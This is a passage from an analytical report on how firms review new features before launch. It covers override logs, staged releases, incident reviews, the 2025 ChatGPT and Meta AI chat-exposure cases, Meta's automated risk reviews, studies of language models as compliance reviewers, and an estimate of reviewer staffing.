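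A low override rate could mean that managers listen to reviewers, or that reviewers have stopped objecting to anything a manager might want. The last row of the log helps to tell these apart. If none of the 12 overridden features caused trouble, reviewers may be raising too many weak concerns. If five did, someone should look at who approved them and why.

Lawyers may dislike keeping a log, because the other side in a lawsuit can demand it and use it to show that the firm knew about a danger. The risk is real, and it could tempt a firm to keep objections out of writing or send them all through its lawyers in the hope of keeping them confidential. But Meta's staff discussed their disagreement in ordinary messages, and those ended up in court anyway. A firm without a log may still have damaging messages, and will find it harder to show the many times it listened to objections.

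Someone other than the people who approve launches should read the log regularly, such as a board committee or an outside assessor. The names in the log make it easy to spot a vice-president who overrules reviewers every month, but only if someone besides that vice-president reads it.

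## Limited release, monitoring and incident reviews

A firm can limit the harm from a flawed feature by releasing it to a small share of users first, even after the feature has passed every test or a manager has overruled a reviewer. A flaw found when 100,000 people have the feature does less harm than one found when 10 million do. This only works if someone is looking for harm and can switch the feature off.

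### Releasing a feature in stages

A messaging app with 10 million users might release its reply suggestions like this (the numbers are invented):

| Stage | Who gets the feature | Pause the release if |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 employees, for a week | The app makes any suggestion that the written safety rules forbid |
| 2 | 100,000 randomly chosen adults, for two weeks | Harassment reports run 25% above those from an equal group without the feature |
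| 3 | 20,000 randomly chosen teenagers, for two weeks | Reports run 50% above the comparison group, or staff confirm one case of grooming that involved a suggestion |
| 4 | Everyone, over a month | Either age group exceeds its limit |

The limit for teenagers is looser because chance affects small counts more. The team should write down the limits before stage 1, for the same reason it sets a release test's threshold before seeing the results.

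Microsoft released several products this way in 2026. Copilot Cowork went to an early-access programme in late March and to all customers in June. Copilot Health went first to selected American adults, similar to those who had taken part in the research before its release. Microsoft gradually released an agent that answers customers' questions on its websites, using A/B tests and keeping the ability to pause or undo changes. Engineers watch errors, delays, usage and feedback, and halt deployment if automated safety tests fall below a set standard. Microsoft's account of the agent doesn't give that standard.

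Usage is a poor measure of harm. A teenager who is being harassed may open the app more often, and a person who publishes a chat by mistake increases the share count. The team therefore needs measures that go up when something is wrong, such as reports, blocked accounts, deleted posts and complaints to customer support.

An absence of complaints is also weak evidence that a feature is safe. If the feature seriously harms one user in 50,000, a release stage with 100,000 users would harm two people on average, with a 14% chance of harming none. If only one victim in ten reports the harm, the chance of receiving no reports rises to 82%.

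Automatic monitors are not enough. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. A release therefore needs an easy way to report harm, and people who don't have the feature should be able to use it too, such as someone chatting with a user who does.

The off switch needs its own test. If the feature runs from the firm's servers, staff can turn it off for everyone at once, but if the code is inside the app, some users will keep it until they install an update. OpenAI took about a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o in 2025, even though the model ran on its own servers. The employee on duty should be able to use the switch without asking the product owner, and should have practised using it. Switching a feature off doesn't undo what it has already done,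 which matters a great deal if it publishes things.

### Harm that an average hides

If the app had released reply suggestions to adults and teenagers together, the results might have looked like this:

| Group | Users with the feature | Harassment reports in an equal group without it | Harassment reports with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 95,000 | 190 | 171 |
| Teenagers | 5,000 | 10 | 25 |
| Everyone | 100,000 | 200 | 196 |

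The total fell slightly while reports from teenagers rose by 150%. A team that watched only the bottom row would have carried on.

LinkedIn has published two methods for finding unequal effects in A/B tests. The first, which Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020) describe in *Fairness through Experimentation*, doesn't require anyone to choose the groups beforehand. It uses the Atkinson index, a measure that economists use to compare income inequality between countries. If *x* is the number of visits each user makes, the index is

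A = 1 − (average of x^(1−ε))^(1/(1−ε)) ÷ (average of x)

where ε expresses how much the decision-maker dislikes inequality. With ε = 0.5, the top part becomes the square of the average √x.

For example, a feature might double the average daily visits of ten users who each visited once a day. If everyone now visits twice, the index is 0. If four people visit five times and six stop coming, the average is still two, but the index is 0.6. A manager with that ε would consider those 20 visits no better than eight spread evenly.

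LinkedIn applied the index to every experiment it ran over about a year, thousands in all. Saint-Jacques and colleagues report that changes with no effect on the average often still affected some people, and that effects on inequality were often unintended.

The index can show that a gap is growing, but not who is losing. In *Representation-Aware Experimentation*, Friedberg, Ambler and Saint-Jacques (2022) added a measure that compares groups chosen in advance, such as men and women, and alerts staff when an experiment has an extreme effect. They also used a program that searches for affected groups nobody had thought of. The program often found none, because differences between groups are hard to detect reliably.

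At the time, LinkedIn was running hundreds of A/B tests a day, so many alerts would have gone off by chance. Friedberg and colleagues therefore divided the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. In the invented example, a gap as large as 10 versus 25 reports would occur by chance about 2% of the time. With 20 comparisons, the threshold would be 0.25%, so the gap for teenagers would not trigger an alert.

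Such caution makes sense for a system that must earn the trust of hundreds of teams, but a false alarm delays a staged release by only a few days. The firm would do better to pick the two or three groups its reviewers were worried about and pause the release on weaker evidence for those groups. It should also count harms directly, since LinkedIn's measures mostly track participation, such as visits and job applications.

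The choice of early users can also distort the results. Employees can describe a fault precisely to the people who built the feature, but they don't include young teenagers. Volunteers tend to like new technology and may forgive its mistakes. Limiting a release to paying subscribers doesn't necessarily keep teenagers out. Snapchat's My AI launched to subscribers, and teenagers made up more than a third of its first daily users. Starting with adults, as Microsoft did with Copilot Health, protects children during the trial but doesn't show what happens when they join. Teenagers need their own stage after the adults' one, with separate limits.

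### Two features that made private chats public

In 2025, users of two popular chatbots unintentionally published private conversations. The features worked as designed, and neither case involved a hack or a model malfunction.

#### ChatGPT's checkbox

ChatGPT users who chose to share a chat saw a small checkbox offering to "make this chat discoverable". The Keyword reported in *OpenAI removes an option that lets ChatGPT chats appear in Google search* that a subtle line of text under the checkbox read, "Allows it to be shown in web searches." Search Engine Journal reported in *OpenAI Is Pulling Shared ChatGPT Chats From Google Search* that OpenAI had quietly introduced the option earlier in the year.

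The problem surfaced in late July, when a journalist at Fast Company found nearly 4,500 of these chats on Google, according to The Washington Times (2025). Engadget's *OpenAI is removing ChatGPT conversations from Google* adds that the chats didn't explicitly identify their authors, but some reportedly contained details that could. Some people presumably meant to publish their chats, and the search may have missed other chats, so the figure doesn't show how many were published by mistake.

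Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI at first called the labelling "sufficiently clear". Within the same week, on 31 July, the company announced it was withdrawing the option because it created "too many opportunities for folks to accidentally share things they didn't intend to". The chats soon disappeared from Google but still appeared in Bing and DuckDuckGo when PCMag checked, according to a copy of its report in APH Networks' *After Backlash, ChatGPT Removes Option to Have Private Chats Indexed by Google*.

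OpenAI described the option as a "short-lived experiment", but that label made no difference to the people the option exposed. The same was true of the police trial of Axon's face-recognition cameras.

#### Meta AI's public feed

Meta released its Meta AI app in late April 2025 with a public feed called Discover, which the company described as "a place to share and explore how others are using AI" (The Week, 2025). On 12 June, Android Authority's *Meta AI’s public feed is a gold mine of accidental oversharing* (2025) reported that people were pressing the Share button without realising that it could post their chats to the feed. Some seemed to think the button saved their chats privately. SiliconANGLE's *Users of new Meta AI app unknowingly make chatbot logs public* (2025) reported a security researcher's findings that the posts included users' addresses and information about court cases.

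According to DIGIT, Meta said that chats are private by default and reach the feed only if the user actively shares them. The problem lasted longer than OpenAI's. Three weeks after the first reports, Mozilla's campaign page *Meta* (2025) was still asking the company for clearer wording, a standard phone sharing menu and a notice to everyone who had posted publicly.

#### What a review could have asked

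Neither company appears to have published an account of any pre-launch review, so outsiders can't tell whether reviewers missed the problem or noticed it and were overruled.

Both companies could point to a deliberate click, but a click doesn't show that the user understood what would happen. A cheap test before release could have measured how many users did. The team would show the sharing screen to 200 people, let them share a made-up chat, and ask who can now read it. If 16 of them wrongly answer "only the person I send it to", the error rate is 8%. At that rate, 100,000 shares would mean about 8,000 accidental publications. During the staged release, the app could ask a sample of users the same question just after they share something.

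OpenAI removed ChatGPT's checkbox seven weeks after the first reports about Meta's feed. Those reports were a reason to re-examine the checkbox if it already existed in June, and they should have been part of its review if OpenAI added it later.

### Reviewing an incident

An incident review should find out why the firm's process let the flaw through, and change that process. The firm should first save the evidence before anyone overwrites it. Sidhu and colleagues distinguish between the technical record, such as logs of what users and the system did, and the organisational record, such as design changes, documented safeguards and approvals. A firm that saves only the technical record can explain how a chat reached Google but not who thought the label was good enough.

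The reviewer then finds the launch record, with its routing answers, assessment, test results and any logged objections, and looks for the first of the four steps that failed. If the ChatGPT checkbox had come from a firm with such records, the review might have gone in one of these directions:

| What the record shows | Failed step | Change to the process |
|---|---|---|
| The option took the fast path, or has no record | Coverage | Add a routing question: "Can anyone beyond the chosen recipients see what a user shares?" |
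| The reviewer checked only whether strangers could guess the link | Detection | Test whether users know who can see a shared chat |
| The reviewer warned that people would misread the label, and the team launched anyway | Action | Block the release until the feature passes that test |
| The team wrote a clear warning, and a later redesign shrank it | Persistence | Repeat the test whenever the screen changes |

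Some cases are harder to classify. For example, the reviewer may have asked for a line of explanation, and the team may have added one that users ignored. This belongs under persistence because the remedy didn't work once people were using the feature, although the practical lesson is that nobody tested the remedy.

A flaw looks obvious once everyone knows about it. Before blaming the original reviewer, the firm can give the same documents, as a seeded case, to five reviewers who haven't heard about the incident. If four of them also miss the flaw, replacing the reviewer won't help, and the firm needs a better question or test.

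#### Checking similar features

The same mistake may exist elsewhere in the firm. To decide what counts as similar, the firm can use a rule from *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026), which groups two incidents together if the same specific mechanism, not just advice to "be more careful", would detect or prevent both.

Under this rule, the answer depends on the remedy. Blocking search engines from shared pages would have prevented ChatGPT's problem but not Meta's, since Meta's feed was inside its own app. Asking users to say who can see a chat they share could have revealed both problems. The firm should therefore run that test on every feature that lets people publish something, including non-AI features such as photo albums and playlists.

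These features are easy to find if the central list of launches includes the answers to factual routing questions. If the search turns up 14 features, the incident review should stay open until it has 14 test results, each with a date and a name, even if someone has already emailed the 14 teams asking them to check their sharing screens.

#### Learning from near misses

Firms can learn from flaws they caught in time, such as one that led them to pause a release at stage 2. Other high-risk industries collect these near misses systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for doing so with AI.

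Microsoft describes a case close to a near miss, in which outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without the standard audit log recording it. Microsoft had a second set of logs, analysed more than 90 million of them, found no evidence of harm to customers, and repaired the audit log. This is a good reason to keep more than one record. But Microsoft doesn't say whether reviewers had considered the gap before release, or whether they now check for it.

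Microsoft has also written standard response plans for 13 types of incident. In 2025 its security centre received over 11,000 submissions, and more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Microsoft says it adjusted its safeguards based on lessons from these cases, which helps products already in use. It is less clear how these lessons changed the questions reviewers ask about the next product.

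### What collections of public incidents show

Several research teams have sorted public incidents by cause. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, read reports of 499 generative AI incidents and recorded every failure that contributed to each. Problems with how people used the system came up 301 times, including 198 cases of malicious use. Development and evaluation accounted for 118 failures, design for 112, and release for only nine. Most incidents harmed people who weren't using the system, such as the subjects of fake images.

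*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) attributes more responsibility to organisations. It covers 202 privacy and ethical incidents from 2023 and 2024 and also allows more than one cause per incident. Organisational decisions contributed to 58% of incidents, the actions of users and other individuals to 34%, technical faults to 12%, and developers' choices to build a harmful function to 5%. The most prominent organisational cause was failing to tell people how an AI system would use their data, or to get their consent.

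The results differ partly because the incidents differ, but also because one incident can fit several categories. A coder could attribute the ChatGPT checkbox incident to users who misunderstood the checkbox, to a release that failed to anticipate how people would use it, or to a company that didn't inform them properly. All three descriptions are reasonable, and each suggests a different remedy. A firm shouldn't conclude from Li and colleagues' nine cases that it can neglect the release stage.

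Blame is even harder to assign from secondhand evidence. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) narrowed 1,256 incidents to 214 that involved work tasks the researchers had surveyed people about. It attributed 83% of these to a mismatch between the AI and what workers wanted, such as a fast system where workers wanted an explainable one. The researchers used an AI model to assess, from news reports, whether each incident would have happened without the mismatch. The paper also holds developers responsible for 74% of the mismatched tasks, but it infers this from the preferences of 197 surveyed developers, not from the people who built the systems.

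Newer collections are larger or more specialised. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 incidents involving AI agents. A check for missed cases found 23 more, all of which fitted the existing categories. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving children and assigns one main failure to each. That makes counting easier, but if a reviewer missed one flaw and a manager ignored another, only one of those failures would be recorded.

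Company records can provide more detail than the public databases, which mostly rely on news reports. As an example of the missing detail, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites whether faulty instructions to the people who rated a model's answers had biased its training. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) examines 150 incidents with a documented root cause, including 53 from private business systems. These are technical breakdowns, such as endless retries, but they show that firms can trace a failure to its source when they keep the records.

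#### Why these collections can't give a catch rate

Public databases leave out the flaws that firms fixed before launch, and they cover the harms that occurred unevenly. Li and colleagues note that sensational subjects such as deepfakes may be overreported, while harms that build up slowly rarely appear because the databases record single events.

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) searched reports of 480 incidents for signs that firms had followed the rules and found evidence of a DPIA in only 0.4%. Since few organisations publish their DPIAs, the figure is weak evidence of how many wrote one.

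In the same study, firms' own monitoring had detected 24 of the 480 incidents, or 5%. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that the database probably underrepresents problems that firms found and fixed internally. They also report that 87.5% of the internally detected incidents at least partly met the EU's monitoring requirement, compared with 5.3% of the others. Much of that gap arises because they considered how an incident was detected when judging whether it met the requirement.

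A firm can have better reviews than another and still have more public incidents. Imagine two firms that each design 100 seriously flawed features. The first firm's reviews prevent 30 of them from doing harm, and journalists notice a tenth of the remaining 70, which makes seven public incidents. The second firm's reviews prevent 80, but the firm is famous and journalists notice half of the remaining 20, which makes ten. Ranking the firms by news reports would wrongly put the second below the first.

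## Using AI to carry out the reviews

Developers who use AI produce changes faster than their colleagues can check them, and some firms now use AI for the checking too, as Meta does in its reviews of new features. These reviews may prevent more or less harm than the old ones did, depending on which parts of the work a firm gives to AI and who checks the results.

### How much more there is to review

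*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their output of pull requests (proposed code changes) within a year. They reached that goal in the tenth month. The company's total pull requests reached 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

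| Share of pull requests that received | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a person's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer went on writing about three commented reviews a month, but approved roughly twice as many changes without a comment.

The code didn't obviously get worse. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, which He and colleagues treat as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they warn that such measures miss many defects and incidents. These measures would also miss most ethical failures, since engineers have no technical reason to reverse a feature that works as planned but embarrasses teenagers. Developers also made so many more changes that reversals per developer still rose by about 40%, so users can face more errors even when the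 error rate is steady.

The people who review features probably face a smaller increase in work than those who review code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. With the newest AI tools, the total gain in coding activity reached 180%, but developers started only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, according to a summary by MIT Sloan. If launches at a firm with 1,000 a year grew as much as releases did, its feature reviewers would face 1,300 a year, compared with 2,800 if launches grew as much as coding activity. Reviewers might also have to recheck existing features more often, as teams change models and instructions.

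Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to steps that still depend on people. A feature review is one such step, so firms have a commercial reason to automate it even if the old reviews worked well.

### Four jobs with different errors

An "AI reviewer" can do any of four jobs. Here is how each might go wrong with the hypothetical retouch button:

| Job | What the AI works from | What it produces | Likely error |
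|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in forms | Design documents, code, forms for earlier features | Draft answers about the feature | It copies "deleted after 30 days" from a similar feature, and nobody checks |
| Matching the design to known rules | The completed form, plus laws and company policies | A list of requirements | It omits the rules on children because the form doesn't mention them |
| Scanning code for breaches | The code | Suspect lines and the rules they may break | It flags harmless lines, or misses harm that depends on what the model draws |
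| Approving a launch | The results of the other jobs | Yes, no, or referral to a person | It approves a button that can undress a classmate |

A person can still correct an error in the first three jobs before launch, but if the AI also approves the launch, the error reaches users.

Errors can also pass from one job to the next. Suppose the AI wrongly writes on the form that the feature deletes pictures after 30 days, when the code keeps them forever. The matching step finds that 30 days complies with company policy, and the launch goes ahead. A code scan could reveal the contradiction because it doesn't rely on the form.

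The second job doesn't always need a language model. Microsoft's routing software, for example, selects requirements based on employees' answers to factual questions. Fixed rules are easier to check, but they can't interpret a vague description.

### Meta's automated risk review

Until 2025, people conducted almost all of Meta's privacy and integrity reviews, and a feature could not go out to billions of users without their approval. In May of that year, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* reported that, according to internal documents, Meta planned to automate up to 90% of risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an "instant decision" listing the risks and the requirements for addressing them. Before launch, the team itself would verify that it had met those requirements. People would still review some projects, such as those with new risks,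 but no longer by default.

Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would handle new and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. The documents also showed that it was considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Both accounts could be true if nine in ten launches are low-risk. But NPR reported that the product teams, which have launch dates to meet, would decide whether a project needed a manual review.

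Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, told IAPP, the professional association for privacy specialists, that parts of this reporting were a mischaracterisation. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said. In his account, people write rules in advance, such as how a product must delete data, and software applies them. Anything the software flags or has no rule for goes to a person.

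That safeguard helps, but a person or the software still has to decide which rules apply to a feature. Even if a person wrote the rule that apps must delete photographs of bystanders, it won't protect those bystanders if the software doesn't detect that the retouch button handles such photographs.

#### Criticism from former staff

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts, and that the company doesn't mainly judge them on privacy. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". An unnamed former executive expected more launches with less scrutiny, and more harm as a result.

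Krieger left before the new system existed, so his remarks are evidence about self-assessment at Meta, not about how well the software works. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade on public policy at Facebook, was more favourable. She thought automation could reduce duplicated work, and that a company wanting both speed and quality would need to use more AI and have people check its work.

Users in the European Union may have more protection. According to an internal announcement, Meta's Irish headquarters would keep control of decisions and oversight for products and user data in the EU. This doesn't show how many European launches a person examines.

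#### Fewer reviewers and a new public account

In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) reported that the company gave no number, but *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (The Week, 2025) put the number at over 100. Michel Protti, the chief privacy officer for products, told staff that a more consistent, automated process had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes". AI would now review low-risk updates, which people would audit later, and people would still review high or novel risks. If the audit happens after launch, it can limit a harm but can't prevent it.

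Meta began cutting about 8,000 more jobs across the company in May 2026, according to NPR's *Meta slashes 8,000 jobs as it pivots towards AI* (2026). The article doesn't include the number of risk reviewers affected.

*How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, March 2026) describes a programme that conducts "tens of thousands" of risk and compliance reviews a year. AI fills in documents, lists requirements, and scans proposals and code for problems during development. In most cases it does a first pass, and experts "double check" its work for accuracy. The stated goal is for manual processes to be "the fallback".

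Earlier warnings are a plausible benefit, since late assessments so often change nothing. But Protti does not report the system's error rate or how many launches it changed or stopped, so no figures support his claim of "dramatically better outcomes".

The time experts spend on each check also matters. If Meta conducts 30,000 reviews a year, a 20-minute check of each would take 10,000 hours, the work of about six full-time employees. A two-hour check of each would take 60,000 hours, the work of about 35. Both would count as double-checking, but a reviewer with 20 minutes may have time only to confirm that the AI's answers look reasonable.

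Auditors could estimate the missing error rate if they checked enough launches. Suppose 27,000 of those 30,000 launches got an automated approval, and auditors found no serious flaws in a random sample of 300. By the same formula as for release tests, up to about 1% of the approvals could still be wrong, or about 270 launches.

#### What regulators have done

Insurance Journal (2023) reported that in May 2023, before the automation, the FTC sought to stop Meta from launching new products without an independent review. No regulator appears to have ruled publicly on whether an automated decision counts as the privacy review that the FTC's 2020 order requires. The order's outside assessors could ask for the system's error rate, though the public might never see it.

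Incidents don't settle the matter either. In June 2026 Meta confirmed that a flaw in an AI tool had led to unauthorised access to Instagram accounts. An email check had failed during password resets. *Meta AI Bug Exposes Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that more than 20,000 accounts were accessed. Outsiders can't blame the automated review for the failure because they don't know whether it had examined the tool.

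### How AI compares with expert reviewers

Language models do best at matching a description to known rules. *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?* (2025) tested ten models on four certification exams for privacy and AI governance professionals, and three scored above 90% on all four. But a launch form may leave out important facts that an exam question would include.

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a real assessment. It used a language model to write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for invented high-risk systems, such as credit-scoring software. Most of the excerpts were meant to breach an article of the EU's AI Act. Three legal experts and ten models rated each excerpt for compliance on a scale from 1 to 5. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the experts' median rating on all but seven excerpts.

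The experts themselves agreed only moderately, and once gave a credit-scoring document a 1 and two 5s. A model that applies one standard to every launch could therefore be an improvement. However, each excerpt was built around a particular breach, so it contained evidence of that breach. A product team may not know its feature has a flaw, let alone describe it.

*PASTA* (2026) describes a tool that compares a system's documentation with several laws at once. It checked documentation against five laws in under two minutes for about $3. Three lawyers, paid $50 an hour, each took almost nine hours to judge a sample of 324 pairs, each made up of a section of documentation and a legal article. On a scale from 0 to 5 for how seriously the section violated the article, the tool's score was within one point of theirs in 94% of cases.

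That figure makes the tool look better than it is, because most of the errors it avoided were in easy cases with little or no violation. If 94% of the pairings deserved a 0 or a 1, a program that always answered 0 would do equally well. The tool tended to rate violations too low in the severe cases, which matter most.

Other models have also been too lenient. In Marino and colleagues' experiment, OpenAI's o3 mini gave a better compliance rating than the experts' median for 54% of the excerpts and a worse one for only 2%. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five models rated cybersecurity risks 1.66 points lower than human experts on average. However, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were slightly stricter than the legal experts. When the researchers told GPT-4o to be harsh, it became less lenient but agreed less well with the experts overall.

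#### Finding risks and reading code

Models did much worse when they had to name the risks themselves. In *PIA-Bench*, Zheng, Mai and colleagues (2026) took 73 privacy assessments by American federal agencies, removed the analysis, and asked five models to list up to ten risks from the remaining description. They compared the lists with the 451 risks the agencies had documented. The best overall model, GPT-5.4-mini, named on average 42% of the documented risks in each assessment, and 44% of its suggestions matched a documented risk.

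Across all runs, the models missed 91% of the risks about people being unable to see, correct or challenge the information an agency holds on them, compared with 31% of those about security and unauthorised access. The European Data Protection Supervisor found a similar bias in human assessors, who relied too heavily on methods from information security, so an AI with the same bias won't make up for what they miss.

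These numbers are not a detection rate for Meta's system or any other. An agency's own list can be incomplete, so some of the unmatched suggestions may have been real risks. The five models were also small, and newer models have since surpassed even the larger ones in the compliance experiments. Newer models would probably score higher, but they couldn't report a fact missing from both the form and the code.

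Code scanning has mixed results. *GDPR-Bench-Android* (2025) tested several methods on 1,951 known GDPR violations in 15 open-source Android projects. The best model reached 61.6% accuracy at locating a violation by line. The best score for naming the GDPR articles that a piece of code violated was 5.75 out of 100, on a measure that weights rare and common articles equally. An engineer could still check the lines a model flags, but software that chooses a remedy based on the article the model names would usually choose wrongly.

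The engineer who checked Google's Street View code for bugs didn't notice that it recorded people's communications. A scanner told to list every kind of data the code collected might have helped catch this.

Engineers at Meta have used language models to decide which existing automated check can verify each of WhatsApp's privacy requirements. Different teams had written the same requirement in different words, so people had matched only 15% of the requirements to a check. *WhatsCode* (Mao, Kapus et al., 2025) reports that AI helped raise this to 53%. Staff accepted 290 batches of the AI's proposals but had to correct 182 of them. The paper doesn't report how often the resulting checks found a flaw in a feature.

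### What a firm gains and loses

The best argument for an AI reviewer is that it can review every launch, including fast-path launches that no person would otherwise see. How much this helps depends on where in the review process the firm uses it. Suppose a firm has 100 seriously flawed features. Its routing sends 60 of them to human reviewers, who identify the flaw in 36. An AI tool can spot the flaw in 40% of the flawed features it reads, and people confirm 80% of its correct warnings.

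| Arrangement | Flaws named |
|---|---|
| People review the 60 features, without AI | 36 |
| AI reads all 100, and people look only at its warnings | 32 |
| People review the 60, and AI reads the other 40 | 49 |

The same tool can produce worse or much better results than before, depending on the arrangement. The second arrangement is the cheapest because people look at the fewest features, so a firm that automates to save money will be drawn to it. The third takes extra work because people also have to deal with false alarms.

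A second AI reviewer adds less than a second person would. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) examined reviews of scientific papers and found that two AI reviewers made the same criticism 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two people. An AI and a person overlapped in only 5.1% of cases, and most of the points that only the AI raised were correct. Although the study covered scientific papers rather than product features, the result supports using AI alongside people instead of using several AI models together.

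#### Learning which answers pass

An instant decision also lets a team try different answers, whereas a human reviewer would probably remember the first ones. If answering yes to "Can users upload pictures of someone else?" produces a dozen requirements, the team can change the answer to no and see whether they go away. It may even convince itself that no is accurate because the upload button is meant for selfies.

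None of these studies measured how often teams change their answers on the review form to get a better result. A firm can make this harder by saving every version of the form, comparing the answers with the code, and having a person review any launch whose answers became safer after a bad result. It shouldn't let one AI write the answers and another approve them unless a person vouches for the facts.

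#### Harms without a precedent

In *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, an analysis for the American privacy group EPIC, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) argue that AI can only repeat patterns from its training. They say a model trained on Meta's past decisions would learn to approve whatever Meta used to approve and could not identify new risks.

The second claim goes too far, since AI tools have suggested harms that people writing prompts for new features had not considered. The first is more convincing, although Meta hasn't said that it trains its reviewer this way. WhatsApp's assistant, for instance, helps staff find earlier privacy reviews of similar projects, but it searches only approved ones. A team that uses it will find precedents for going ahead but may never see similar projects that reviewers rejected. Including rejected projects in the search would be an easy improvement.

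Software that applies written rules will also repeat any mistake in them, such as the passage on children in Meta's chatbot standards.

Sending unfamiliar cases to people helps only if the software can identify which cases are unfamiliar. ChatGPT's option to make a shared chat "discoverable" could easily have looked like an ordinary sharing feature, with a checkbox and the user's consent. A program could have matched it to the rules for sharing and approved it without checking whether users understood the label. A firm can measure how often its own system makes this kind of mistake by submitting test cases with known harms, leaving the harmful fact off the form in some of them.

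## A review system for ten thousand launches a year

Suppose a firm launches 10,000 features a year. Every figure about this firm is an assumption that a real firm should replace with its own. It sends 8,500 launches down the fast path, gives 1,200 a standard review, and gives a much longer review to the 300 that are new kinds of feature or could do serious harm. Reviewers also audit a random sample of 300 fast-path launches.

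| Work | Launches | Reviewer hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast path | 8,500 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard review | 1,200 | 8 | 9,600 |
| High-stakes review | 300 | 60 | 18,000 |
| Audit of fast-path launches | 300 | 4 | 1,200 |
| Total | | | 28,800 |

The firm needs 18 full-time reviewers if each works 1,600 hours a year. High-stakes reviews take more than 60% of the review time, so staffing depends mostly on how many of them there are and how long each one takes.

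### Testing the assumptions against real figures

Published figures on review time are scarce and measure different things. Some of the shortest come from *PrivacyMotiv* (2025), which reports on 16 designers whose ordinary design reviews typically took 10 to 30 minutes per project or person. None of the 16 had ever conducted a privacy review.

Privacy assessments take far longer. Bracy's *TRUSTe Unveils PIA Benchmarking Results* describes a December 2014 survey of 203 people at large organisations, in which 65% said an average assessment took at least 100 employee hours. The survey is old, and TRUSTe sold privacy services.

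California's privacy regulator more recently estimated that its draft rules would add 120 hours of work to a firm's first risk assessment (CPPA, 2024). That figure covers only organising and recording information that existing law already required firms to consider. The estimate describes complete assessments as "typically months-long processes involving multiple employees". The regulator later narrowed the draft considerably, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025), so the final rules may take less work.

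Sixty hours therefore looks low for a high-stakes review, although the real figures include the product team's time and the invented figure doesn't. If reviewers alone needed 120 hours, the firm would need 29 reviewers instead of 18. The eight-hour figure has no direct support. Paperwork could easily take up some of those hours, since Protti writes that Meta's experts often spent hours on standard forms before a review could start.

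The invented firm sends 15% of its launches to a reviewer. In the survey by Hansen and colleagues, 45% of respondents said that about a quarter of the data uses they screened went on to a full DPIA, and the others reported about half or more. Those organisations screen only uses of personal data, while the firm counts every launch, so its share should be lower. If it sent 25% to a reviewer, it would need five more people to handle the extra 1,000 standard reviews. Meta reportedly plans to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, which suggests that a fast path for 85% of launches is realistic, but not that it is safe.

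Meta reported an average of 1,200 reviews a month in *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023) and now reports 1,800 in its *Privacy progress update*. The newer figure amounts to 21,600 a year, about twice the invented firm's number of launches. Part of the increase may come from counting more things, since the newer figure includes "data practices" as well as products and features.

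Meta also employs many more people per review. *Reflecting on Meta’s $8 Billion Investment in Privacy* (Protti, 2025) reports that more than 3,000 employees supported the company's privacy programme, which then covered 1,400 reviews a month. That is fewer than six reviews a year per employee, compared with 83 per reviewer at the invented firm. Most of those employees presumably do other work, such as building the software that deletes data on request. The invented firm's eighteen reviewers would need other staff to build the safeguards they ask for.

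The 28,800 hours also leave out later checks on features already in use. California's estimate assumes that assessments cost 15–30% as much in later years as in the first. At 20%, an annual check of a high-stakes feature would take 12 hours. The firm would spend 3,600 hours on these checks in its second year and 10,800 in its fourth, when 900 older features could be in use. The fourth-year checks would require almost seven more reviewers, even if the number of launches did not rise.

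### The parts of the system

A product team first answers factual routing questions about the feature. If the answers trigger no review and the feature uses only pre-approved designs, it takes the fast path. Otherwise, a reviewer examines the feature and writes down the conditions it must meet. Release tests check those conditions, and the release software blocks the launch until the feature meets them or a named executive overrides the block. Each override goes into a log.

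| Part | Evidence that it works | How its cost grows |
|---|---|---|
| Factual routing questions | Moderate: regulators and practitioners have seen vague questions hide risks, but the studies give no error rate for factual ones | By a few minutes of the team's time per launch |
| Pre-approved designs | Weak: Meta uses something similar at scale but publishes no results | With the number of designs |
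| Reusable release tests | Strong for harms that someone has named, none for other harms | Mostly with the number of tests |
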